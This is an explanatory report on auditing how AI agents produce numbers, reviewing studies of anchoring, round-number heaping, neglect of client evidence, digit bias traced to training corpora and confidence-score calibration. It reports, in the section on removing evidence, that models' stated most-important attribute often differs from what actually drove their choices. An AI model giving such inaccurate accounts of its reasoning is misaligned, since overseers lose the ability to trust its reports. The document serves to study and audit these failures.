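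Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found steps like this in language models. They asked models whether it was wise to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously humid one. A rule scored each question from −3 to +3 by how much closer the tool would bring conditions to normal. In most of the 21 models with reliable fits, the share of "yes" answers jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. No model said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. This is mostly appropriate for a yes-or-no question, since a score of +1 already justifies a yes, but it would be a serious fault in a cost estimate.

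Their method also separates how well a model reads the evidence from a constant bias towards one answer. On a benchmark that tests when to call a software tool, the small models gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost equal accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. In the boiler equation, this kind of bias appears in the constant a, while a failure to read the invoices lowers s, and the two problems need different remedies.

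Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. With 1,000 answers spread over 100 evidence values, agent D would appear to convey about 0.76 bits, when the true figure is 0. Grouping the evidence into ten levels lowers this error to about 0.06 bits. To correct for it, the auditor can shuffle the answers among the prompts many times, recompute the mutual information each time, and subtract the average from the original estimate.

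### Controls for anchoring

The approval limit needs its own random draw because a stray number can make an agent look responsive when it isn't. Suppose an agent gives these answers:

| Average of the invoices | Answer with a limit of $300 | Answer with a limit of $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $400 | $540 |
| $900 | $700 | $840 |

Raising the average by $500 adds $300 to the answer, so s is 0.6. Raising the limit by $700 adds $140, so g is 0.2. An auditor who tested only small repairs with a low limit and large repairs with a high one would see the answer rise from $400 to $840 and calculate a slope of 0.88. Records from real use could easily have this pairing, because expensive buildings tend to have higher limits.

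Adding a sentence with a number in it changes the prompt in two ways, because both the sentence and the number are new. To isolate the number's effect, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* puts an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before a factual question and compares the answers with those to a control prompt, in which a string of Xs of the same token length replaces the number. The answers moved towards the number in all four small models tested. In the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, high numbers raised the average answer by 20% of the range of options and low numbers reduced it by 14%. On a question whose options ran from 15 to 49 days, 20% is about 7 days. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were only 2% and 6%.

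*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a number in a prompt. Seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included details of an earlier evaluation. The effect was generally smaller in a version that presented the task as a revision. But the two versions differed in more than the earlier score, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the drop was due to the number itself.

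Jhang measured anchoring with an index that doesn't depend on the units:

anchoring index = [ln(answer after the high number) − ln(answer after the low number)] ÷ [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The high number was 1.5 times the true value, and the low number was the true value divided by 1.5. If the true value is 300, the numbers are 450 and 200. A model that answers 310 after the high number and 290 after the low one has an index of 0.08, and a model that repeats each number has an index of 1.

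When Jhang told the models that the numbers came from an unrelated random-number generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices, and the open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of only 0.04. Qwen3-8B's index was 0.95, so its answers followed the random numbers almost completely. An auditor who mistook the random number for evidence would therefore find that Qwen3-8B did extremely well on a slope test.

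A low index on factual questions is weak reassurance, however, because a model that has learned the answer can produce it without relying on a hint. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on real facts and on invented quantities, such as figures for commodities that don't exist. Anchoring was exactly zero on the facts and nearly total on the invented quantities. Bose points out that anchoring on the invented quantities could be entirely rational, since the number in the prompt was the only information the model had.

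Neither type of question resembles the boiler repair, where the agent has evidence but can't have memorised the answer. The anchoring test should therefore use the same prompts as the slope test, with the invoices included. Repeating it with two invoices instead of forty would show whether the anchoring gets stronger. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also recommends using alternatives to the famous anchoring questions, which models may have memorised from psychology papers, and adding a positive control, a condition expected to produce anchoring. If the positive control doesn't produce it, the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out anchoring in a model.

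### Investment advice for 1,000 invented clients

In *One Size Fits None*, Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo measured both rounding and the use of evidence in the same answers. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model) to act as financial advisers. Each prompt described a client and listed 20 investment products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. The model had to choose products, assign them percentages that added up to 100, and explain its choices.

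The 1,000 fictional clients ranged in age from 25 to 75 and in income from $15,000 to $920,000. They also differed in savings, debt, number of dependents, education, marital status, investment experience, time horizon and stated tolerance for risk. Ross and Lo generated them with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each characteristic's range into equal slices and samples from every slice. The correlations between the numerical characteristics were below 0.07. Among real people, older clients tend to have more savings, so it would be hard to tell whether a model was responding to age or to savings.

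This design changes every characteristic at once, so it needs a statistical step to separate their effects. For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts the adviser's percentage from the client's characteristics. They used either a ridge regression, which is a form of linear regression, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, depending on which predicted better. Two numbers summarise the result. R² is the share of the variation in percentages that the surrogate can predict for clients it was not fitted on. Feature concentration (FC) describes how many characteristics the surrogate relies on:

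FC = s₁² + s₂² + ... + s_k²

Here s₁ to s_k are the characteristics' shares of the predictive weight, which add up to 1. FC is 1 if one characteristic has all the weight and 1/k if all k share it equally.

Without web search, 89% to 100% of the percentages were multiples of 5, with GPT-4o at 100%. These shares correspond to Whipple scores of about 445 to 500, or 0.87 to 1.00 on the rescaled index b.

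For stocks, GPT-4o's surrogate had an R² of 0.88, so the most heavily rounded answers in the study were also highly predictable from the client's profile. Rounding to the nearest 5 typically moves a percentage by only a point or two, which is small compared with the difference between a client with 20% in stocks and one with 70%. GPT-4o resembles agent A in this respect, and a heaping index could not have distinguished it from agent B.

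But GPT-4o used very little of the profile. Its FC for stocks was 0.78, nearly all of it due to stated risk tolerance, which had 88% of the predictive weight. Income had very little influence. Ross and Lo give a range of 57% to 88% for risk tolerance's weight in most models, though their detailed results for stocks go slightly lower, as the table shows. Neglecting most of the evidence could cost GPT-4o's clients a lot, whereas its rounding cost them almost nothing, and reporting 43.7% instead of 45% would not have made it take more account of their incomes.

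| Model | Weight of risk tolerance for stocks, no search | With search | Similarity between clients' portfolios, no search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 0.36 | 0.43 |

A high FC can be reasonable. For tax-advantaged accounts, the strongest influence in all four models was whether the client had an education goal, which carried 84% of the weight in GPT-4o. The options included a college savings plan, which is of little use to anyone without such a goal.

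In a second round, Ross and Lo required the models to search the web for interest rates and market conditions before answering. In the GPT-5.4 models, the share of multiples of 5 fell from 89–97% to 63–69%, and b fell from 0.87–0.96 to 0.54–0.61. GPT-4o barely changed, with b falling from 1.00 to 0.95.

The effect on the use of client profiles was mixed. In GPT-4o, FC fell by 65% for cash and savings and by 45% for tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo report that FC rose by 16% for stocks, but this conflicts with the drop they report in the weight of risk tolerance, from 88.2% to 80.8%. When the largest weight is 80.8%, FC can't be above 0.69. Changes in the GPT-5.4 models were smaller and went in both directions.

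The last two columns of the table measure how much different clients' portfolios overlap, where 1 means that every client gets the same portfolio. Search made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients, so an auditor who tracked only b would have reported a large improvement while the advice became less personal. Ross and Lo suggest that search pulls the models towards a common set of current products. The searches provided new information about markets but none about the client, which fits that explanation.

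### Percentages that must add up to 100

The index b in this study assumes that one percentage in five would be a multiple of 5 if there were no preference for them. That baseline is slightly too high when the percentages must add up to 100. If an adviser divides 100 points among ten products at random, with at least one point each, small percentages are the most common. Because 1 to 4 all come before the first multiple of 5, only 16.4% of the percentages would be multiples of 5. With five products, 18.4% would be.

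Using 16.4% instead of 20% hardly changes b when 89% of the percentages are multiples of 5. How an auditor records products the model did not choose matters much more. If they are recorded as 0%, a portfolio of eight products from a menu of 20 contains twelve zeros. Zeros count as multiples of 5, so at least 60% of the entries are multiples of 5 whatever percentages the model gives the eight products it chose.

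A random division is also a doubtful standard, because human advisers surely favour round percentages too. Nobody knows a client's future well enough to justify 43.7% over 45%. Without portfolios from human advisers for the same clients, we can use b to measure how much the models round, but not to judge whether they round too much.

### Removing one piece of evidence at a time

A surrogate model can show which inputs are associated with the answers, and removing an input tests whether the answers depend on it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) used both methods and also asked the models what had mattered most.

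They gave models choices between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so there was always a trade-off. The models chose an option and named the most important attribute. Freedman and Toni then fitted an equation to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β × (A's rating − B's rating)

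The sum runs over the four attributes, with low, medium and high coded as −1, 0 and 1. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice is the behavioural driver.

The equation predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the models were responding consistently to the ratings. But the attribute a model named matched the one that drove its choices in only 61.0% of cases. Some mismatches were close calls between two attributes. The mismatch rate was 11% when one attribute clearly led and 42% when the top two were nearly tied.

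To find out which account was better, Freedman and Toni changed the evidence in two ways. In the "drop" test they deleted an attribute's ratings from the prompt. In the "equalise" test they left the attribute in but set it to medium for both options. They applied both tests to 314 cases in which the named attribute and the behavioural driver differed:

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed after altering the named attribute | Choice changed after altering the behavioural driver |
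| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | 36.0% | 59.2% |
| Equalise | 30.6% | 59.6% |

An auditor should therefore not ask an agent which invoices it used and trust the reply. Changing the invoices is more reliable.

These percentages include some changes unrelated to the evidence. Across the study, two versions of the same problem that differed only in layout or by chance led to different choices about 27% of the time. The comparison between the columns still holds, since chance affects both, but 30.6% on its own would be hard to tell from noise. This is why the boiler experiment includes unchanged prompts sent several times.

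Dropping and equalising can also give different results, because a model may treat a missing item as information, such as taking the absence of a safety rating as a bad sign. Equalising avoids this and keeps the prompt's length and format the same. For the invoices, dropping would mean deleting those for emergency call-outs, and equalising would mean changing their amounts to the average of the rest. If both produce the same shift in the estimate, the amounts probably caused it.

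Freedman and Toni also included an irrelevant attribute in some versions of the drug problem, either packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border. The models named it in at most 0.3% of replies, and it was the behavioural driver in at most 1.6%. But all the problems were short and artificial, with four ratings in a small grid, so ignoring a label's border was much easier than ignoring an approval limit in a long set of instructions.

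### When no answer is correct

Calculating the mean error requires a correct answer, and investment advice doesn't have one because reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio. Ross and Lo argue that their test doesn't need a correct answer, because under any reasonable rule, advice should not depend almost entirely on one characteristic of the client. Legal standards require an adviser to consider a client's finances as well as their wishes.

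That argument can establish neglect, but not how strong the response should be. Suppose one model lowers the share of stocks by 1 point for each year of a client's age and another lowers it by 0.2 points. Both use age, and the experiment can measure the two slopes precisely without showing which is better for the client. Even the finding of neglect is open to dispute. Ross and Lo acknowledge that earlier researchers found the same reliance on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate under standard portfolio theory. They reply that people report their own risk tolerance unreliably, and that someone may be willing to take a risk they can't afford. More data on the models' sensitivity would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what good advice is.

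Some checks don't require knowing the right answer. The direction in which an answer should move is often clear even when the size of the change isn't. For example, a client who needs the money in two years should not get more stocks than an otherwise identical client who needs it in thirty. Irrelevant details should not change the answer at all.

When it is unclear whether a detail should change the answer, an auditor can use expert judgement as the reference. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) altered descriptions of patients and asked models whether each patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed a test or referral. Because the alterations might have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated their analysis on only the cases where the majority of physicians gave the same recommendation before and after. The physicians' performance on these cases changed by 0.8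 percentage points on average, while the models' performance still fell substantially. This is good evidence that the models were reacting to something they should have ignored. The test would not detect a model that fails to react when it should, so the auditor also needs cases where the experts do change their recommendations.

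## Tracing a preferred number to the training corpus

Suppose the slope test has shown that the agent answers $500 whatever its invoices contain. Corpus frequency is only one possible reason it gives that number.

Three tests can narrow this down. They start with the weakest:

1. Count how often each number appears in an open corpus, and check whether the model prefers the common ones.
2. Compare the base model with its tuned version, to find out at which stage of training the preference appears.
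3. Change the model's internals or, better, its training text, and check whether the preference changes too.

### Counting numbers in context

A raw count of "15" mixes minutes, percentages, ages and page numbers. Suppose a corpus contains 15 and 25 equally often overall, but "15 minutes" is eight times as common as "25 minutes", and "25 percent" is twice as common as "15 percent". A model that gives durations of 15 minutes eight times as often as 25 matches its training text exactly. The raw counts would suggest that frequency has nothing to do with it. The auditor therefore needs each number's share within the relevant context:

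P(n | context) = (times n appears in the context) ÷ (times any number appears in the context)

Whether a model's preferred number appears common in text can depend on which text is counted. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B to answer questions and give their confidence as a percentage. The most common reply was 95%, which is rare among the percentages in RACE, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Wikipedia had a similar distribution of percentages to RACE. Obadinma and Zhu concluded that the models were not simply reproducing the percentages in related text. But when they counted only phrases like "X% sure" in Reddit conversations, they found a skew towards high values that resembled the models' own. The resemblance suggests that the models' preference comes from their training text but doesn't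 establish it, because the comparison was between charts and neither model's training data is public.

The same percentage can have several meanings. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) found spikes at 50%, 95% and 100% in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public training corpus, and suggested the phrase "95% confidence interval" as one possible cause. It also examined more than 500 uses of "100%" and found that people often write it when they are uncertain.

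How often a number appears also depends on the type of text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found that 100 is exceptionally common among percentages in newspapers, which quote people expressing absolute certainty, while 50 is much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They also compared how often each confidence value appeared in text and in commercial models' answers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. τ ranged from 0.06 to 0.47, so the relationship was positive but often weak.

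Narrow contexts leave few examples to count. If "$500" appears near "boiler repair" 25 times and "$480" 16 times, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

### Tokenization, size and roundness

A model's preferences can match the counts for reasons other than frequency, such as how the model divides numbers into tokens. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B write one digit at a time, while Llama-3.1-8B can write several digits as one token. In a digit-by-digit model, the tendency to write 0 after 5 may come from 50, 5,000 and 50,000 as well as from 500, so the count of "500" alone is the wrong one to use. The counting program may also miss "$500" and "500" followed by a comma if it splits text only at spaces.

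Size is another confound. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, but they are also easier to calculate with and more often correct. The auditor can allow for size and roundness with a regression:

log P(n) = a + b × log C(n) + c × log n + d × R(n)

P(n) is the model's probability of answering n when shown no invoices, C(n) is the count of n in the right context, and R(n) is 1 for round numbers and 0 for others. The coefficient b measures how strongly the preference depends on frequency. If "$500" is ten times as common as "$490" and nothing else differs, b = 1 makes the model ten times as likely to answer 500. With b = 0.5 it is about three times as likely, and with b = 0 the counts make no difference. The regression should also include the share of real bills at each amount, because otherwise b will partly measure what the model has learned about real prices.

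Roundness is the hardest factor to separate from frequency, since nearly all common prices are round. A model may have learned a general rule that estimates end in zeros, without favoring 500 in particular. Numbers that are common for unrelated reasons can help separate the two, such as 365 from the calendar and 404 from web error pages. If raw frequency drives the answers, the model should estimate $365 and $404 too often. If it doesn't, the more likely explanation is a rounding rule or how often each number appears as a price.

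P(n) has to come from prompts that favour no answer. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, did this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked how far each had been shifted. All 26 answers, from 0 to 25, were equally plausible. Their method treats the model's preference between two answers, on a logarithmic scale, as a sum:

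observed preference = prior + evidence + noise

Random strings make the evidence term zero, so averaging over many prompts leaves the prior. None of the three models tested had a uniform prior, and each had a different pattern. This variation is a reason to doubt that shared web frequencies are the whole explanation, although the models' training texts also differed.

### Frequency and accuracy

Researchers first linked number frequency to mistakes in arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested three models trained on the Pile, so they could count every number in the training text. They compared accuracy on the tenth of problems whose first number was most frequent with accuracy on the tenth whose first number was least frequent. After two worked examples, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of multiplications right overall, and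 its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth than on the least frequent. For addition, its overall accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the least frequent numbers appeared millions of times in the corpus.

The researchers also counted how often words and numbers appeared together within a five-word window. When they ranked multiplications by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, the gap grew to 89.9 points. They used the same window to choose numbers that often appear near units of time, for problems such as converting 24 hours to minutes. Frequency mattered for most conversions but hardly at all for decades to years, which only requires adding a zero.

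Number size probably explains part of the multiplication gap, since 3 × 12 is easier than 87 × 12 and 3 is more common than 87. It can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between 24 and 23. These experiments measured whether a model can calculate with common numbers, not whether it prefers to answer with them.

*Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 study that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on counting, mainly argues that a system trained to predict text will do better when the correct answer is itself a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. Favouring sensible messages is partly reasonable, because most encrypted messages are sensible, but it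 is a fault when the letters clearly spell out something else.

The 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found the same pattern in OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and also varied how common the task was. Shifting letters by 13 places is a popular way to hide text online, and shifting by 12 is rare. The two were about equally easy for o1 when the message was probable, but o1 did worse on the 12-place shift when the message was improbable. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time, and with the second letters 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. An auditor of a reasoning model should therefore record how many reasoning tokens it uses as well as what it answers, because accuracy alone can miss some of the difficulty.

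*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model. R1 decoded a message correctly after a long chain of reasoning, but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because it "does not make sense in English". When the task was to encode a meaningless string, all five of its outputs contained an error. So few outputs can't establish how large the effect is, and both o1 and R1 are far behind current models.

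Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether word frequency is linked to how models use evidence. They asked 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to judge whether users' requests were safe, then supplied explanations of unfamiliar terms in the requests. The models changed their verdicts less often when the words in a request were common in FineWeb, a large collection of web text. This may simply be because the models had already learned what common words mean, so the explanations added little.

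In a second experiment, Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe". The new definitions required changing more than 15% of the verdicts on one dataset, but the models changed only about 5%. When the researchers kept the new definitions but renamed the labels "1" and "2", the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often. The models could evidently follow the new definitions, so something they had learned about the word "unsafe" was interfering. Alloula and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is part of tuning, rather than to word frequency.

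### Benford's law and digit bias

Benford's law concerns the first digits of numbers. In many collections of real-world figures, the share of numbers that start with the digit d is:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 7.9% with 5 and 4.6% with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881, when he saw that the early pages of logarithm books were the most worn, and the physicist Frank Benford confirmed it in over 20 datasets in 1938. The pattern arises when quantities grow by percentages. A price of $100 has to double before its first digit changes, but a price of $900 has to rise by only 11%.

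The corpus in which Shao and colleagues counted digits for *Benford's Curse* was Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection for training open models, and its digit frequencies followed the law closely. They gave six open models seven kinds of problem:

- addition and subtraction
- multiplication
- division
- evaluating a function
- finding a root to the nearest integer
- solving a linear equation
- continuing a sequence

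Each kind had more than 1,000 examples. Although the correct answers were balanced, all six models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and the model's first wrong digits closely followed Benford's law.

The bias also affected a task that required almost no calculation. Shao and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to double the last number in a sequence. The model was right more often when that number had small digits. When the sequence ended in 1.81, 8.26, it took 1.81 as the last number. As with the boiler agent's error, the correct number was in the prompt.

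The link to the corpus is weaker than it looks because small first digits are also common in correct arithmetic. In the multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9, 18 of the 81 products start with 1 and only 3 start with 9. A small first digit is therefore a sensible guess when a model fails to finish a calculation, but it is a mistake in a test whose answers are balanced across first digits.

Benford's law also can't explain a preference for 500. It makes 5 an uncommon first digit and predicts almost no preference among the last digits of long numbers. A model that relied on it would answer with a number from 100 to 199 much more often than with 500. *Benford's Curse* is evidence that models learn digit frequencies, but tracing heaping on round numbers to the training corpus requires separate counts of how often those numbers appear there.

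### Comparing base and tuned models

In the earlier random-number tests, the tuned models avoided multiples of 10, but the models that had only been pretrained did not. This is good evidence that raw pretraining frequency did not cause the avoidance.

This inference could fail because pretraining text also contains people choosing random numbers, and those people may avoid round ones. A base model could have learned this habit without showing it, because its prompt did not resemble such text. Tuning would then have brought out the habit rather than created it. To check, a researcher could give the base and tuned models the same plain-text prompts, including several that describe someone picking a number at random. If the base model does not avoid round numbers under any of them, the case against pretraining as the source is much stronger.

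The preference may instead come from frequency in the tuning data. If thousands of example conversations contain a random number and hardly any of those numbers are round, the tuned model has learned from frequency too. The comparison rules out frequency in the pretraining corpus but not in the tuning data.

If a model prefers the same number before and after tuning, the preference may come from how often that number appeared in the pretraining data. But the model could instead have learned accurate prices. The tokenizer could also be the cause, because both versions use the same one and any preference created by how it splits numbers would appear in both.

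### Changing the model's internals

Shao and colleagues found that the models' preference for small digits emerges mostly in the feed-forward blocks of the final layers, which process each token's position separately. They scored every neuron in these blocks by how strongly its output favours each digit. The total scores for each digit had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the corpus. But two sets of values that both fall from digit 1 to digit 9 will nearly always correlate strongly. Even values that fall in a straight line have a correlation of 0.86 with Benford's percentages.

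To test for a causal effect, they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table gives the results for linear equations. The last column is the share of repaired answers minus the net change in accuracy.

| Model | Share of digits that were 1, before and after | Wrong answers repaired, as a share of all questions | Net change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers spoiled, as a share of all questions |
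| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 16.2%, 13.0% | 0.76% | +0.49 | 0.27% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5%, 10.9% | 1.94% | +0.19 | 1.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9%, 14.1% | 5.05% | +0.68 | 4.37% |
| Gemma2-9B | 11.0%, 11.0% | 2.14% | +0.29 | 1.85% |

Across the four kinds of problem the paper reports, the edit repaired between 0.18% and 5.05% of answers, and accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 points. The paper is inconsistent about some of the accuracy changes. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, its appendix gives −0.39 instead of +0.68.

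Shao and colleagues argue that the repairs are unlikely to be coincidental and therefore show that digit bias causes errors, but their results leave room for doubt. In Gemma2-9B, the share of 1s hardly changed, yet the edit repaired 2.14% of the answers. On root-finding, Mistral-7B's share of 1s fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, but only 0.35% of the answers were repaired and accuracy fell slightly. If an excess of 1s were causing the errors, removing more 1s should generally have repaired more answers. Any small disturbance will change some answers that were nearly ties, and the tables include no control that switched off the same number of random neurons. The researchers acknowledge that showing a causal link to the corpus would require changing the training itself.

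Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, included a random control when they tried to remove the influence of frequency on factual answers. Just before a model writes a token, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the product of the two. Ruscio and Thompson combined the token vectors, weighted by how common each token is, into a single frequency direction r of length 1. They then removed that direction from the state:

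h′ = h − (h · r) r

One test used questions such as where someone was born. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average state already gave the wrong answer a higher score than the right one in 67% to 82% of failures, and its token scores correlated with token frequency at 0.50 to 0.57. Removing the frequency direction corrected few failures, although the correlation had made frequency seem a likely cause. The correct token won in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size. In five Qwen3 models, removing the direction worked no better than the random change.

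By contrast, raising the state's support for the correct token to the level typical of successful answers made that token rank first in 83% to 92% of failures in the eight models. This isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing the answer in advance, and most of the full answers still went wrong after the first token. But the result suggests that the main problem was too little support for the right answer rather than too much for a common one. If the same is true of the boiler agent, removing its preference for 500 would leave it with another poorly supported number.

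That extension to numbers is uncertain. Ruscio and Thompson tested facts, and they measured token frequency in a sample of Wikipedia rather than in the models' training data. The direction they removed may also carry information other than frequency.

### Changing the training text

The most convincing test would change how often the model reads "$500" and leave everything else alone. With an open model and its corpus, a researcher could do it as follows:

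1. Start from a checkpoint saved partway through pretraining, and make three copies of the text that comes next.
2. In one copy, replace half of the "$500" prices with nearby amounts, such as $480 or $510.
3. In another, make the same number of replacements where 500 is not a price, as in the names of races and stock indices. Leave the last copy unchanged.
4. Continue training on each copy with several random seeds, and give all the resulting models the same tuning.
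5. Measure how likely each model is to answer 500 without invoices, and how far its answers move with them.

If the preference weakens only when the numeral is replaced in prices, its frequency as a price matters. If both kinds of replacement weaken the preference, the model is responding to the numeral wherever it appears. If neither does, the cause could be tuning or a general rounding rule, or the earlier part of pretraining may have fixed the preference too firmly to change. Training from scratch would avoid that last problem but take far more compute, and the result might not carry over from a small model to a large one.

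A less resource-intensive approach is to look for the training examples that most affect an answer. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) describes a method for stated confidence that retrieves two sets of training examples for each question. Ten examples resemble the question and answer, and ten resemble only the request for confidence and the stated score. The method searches the pretraining and post-training data separately and compares the influence of the two sets. For the boiler agent, one set would contain texts about boiler repairs and the other would contain unrelated texts that mention $500. If the unrelated texts had more influence, that would suggest the number came from frequency rather than knowledge. However, the search ranks examples by shared words, so it could miss influential texts that use different ones.

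### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Most agents run on closed models, whose developers publish neither the training corpus nor the base version. Outsiders can still correlate the answers with counts from public text, but Ulmer and colleagues point out that they could not tell whether the corpora they used were in the models' training data. Several explanations would fit even a strong correlation equally well. "$500" may have appeared very often in the pretraining data, the tuning examples may have contained many round estimates, or the model may have learned what boiler repairs cost.

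Behavioural tests can at least help distinguish a preference for the numeral 500 from an estimate of $500. An auditor could ask for the repair cost without providing invoices, first in dollars and then in an invented currency worth 80 cents. An agent that estimates the cost at $500 should answer 625 in the second case, while one that favours the numeral may answer 500 both times. The auditor could also adapt the experiment with renamed safety labels by listing narrow price bands in random order, each marked with a letter, and asking for the letter of the right band. If the preference for $500 disappears when the agent no longer has to write the number, the preference is probably for the numeral.

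None of this shows when the model acquired the preference. An outside auditor can report that an agent favours the numeral 500 regardless of what is on its invoices, but only someone with access to the training data and earlier checkpoints can establish that corpus frequency is the reason.

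## Auditing confidence scores and grades

Suppose the property manager asks the agent to rate its confidence in each repair estimate from 0 to 100 and plans to check only those with low ratings. This works only if wrong estimates tend to get lower ratings than right ones. If the agent answers 95 every time, the manager can't tell which estimates to check.

Confidence ratings are easier to audit than cost estimates because the auditor can use questions with known answers. Researchers have also documented heaping more thoroughly in these ratings and in the grades models give to people's work than in prices or times.

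### Confidence from 0 to 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models 3,136 questions from three datasets: exam questions, school maths problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings covered 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers. Between 88.7% and 96.5% of the ratings were multiples of 5, which gives Whipple scores of about 444 to 483. Yet Ansari found that tuned models avoid round numbers when asked for a random number.

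| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers with that rating | Accuracy at that rating | Accuracy overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% |

People also round the probabilities they state, as Ulmer and colleagues note, so an even spread is not a fair comparison for a model's confidence scores. Even a single repeated score can be justified, because a model that answers 95% of questions correctly but cannot tell which answers are wrong should report 95 every time.

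The accuracy at each rating is therefore a better check than the heaping index. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those, only one point above its overall accuracy. A rating of 100 was therefore almost useless for judging whether an answer was correct. If the model had rated every answer 78, it would have been well calibrated but no more useful for deciding which answers to check.

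Heaping also makes expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, sensitive to the choice of bins. This measure sorts the ratings into bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so moving the edge of a bin past 95 can put almost half the answers in a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on the exam questions, the error was 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. With so few distinct ratings in use, an auditor can skip the bins and report the accuracy at each rating.

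### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang also tested whether other scales produce better ratings. They used meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In their version, a rating is "high" if it is above a cut-off, such as 90% of the range, and:

meta-d′ = z(share of right answers rated high) − z(share of wrong answers rated high)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. If a model gives high ratings to 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or 1.09, and if it gives them to 80% of both, meta-d′ is 0.

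A scale from 0 to 20 worked best. Averaged over the six models and a smaller seventh, meta-d′ was 1.34 on a 0–5 scale, 1.59 on 0–20 and 1.51 on 0–100. The gain over 0–100 appeared in every model but was small. For a model that gives high confidence to 40% of its wrong answers, switching from 0–100 to 0–20 would raise the share of right answers given high confidence from about 89.6% to 90.9%.

The 21 steps of the 0–20 scale correspond to the multiples of 5 on the 0–100 scale, which the models were already using for about nine answers in ten. The shorter scale therefore removed few ratings that the models used, so any improvement must come from their choosing differently among the ratings that remained. Heaping became weaker but did not disappear. On the exam questions, 61.3% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the 0–20 scale were multiples of 5, whereas an even spread would produce 24%.

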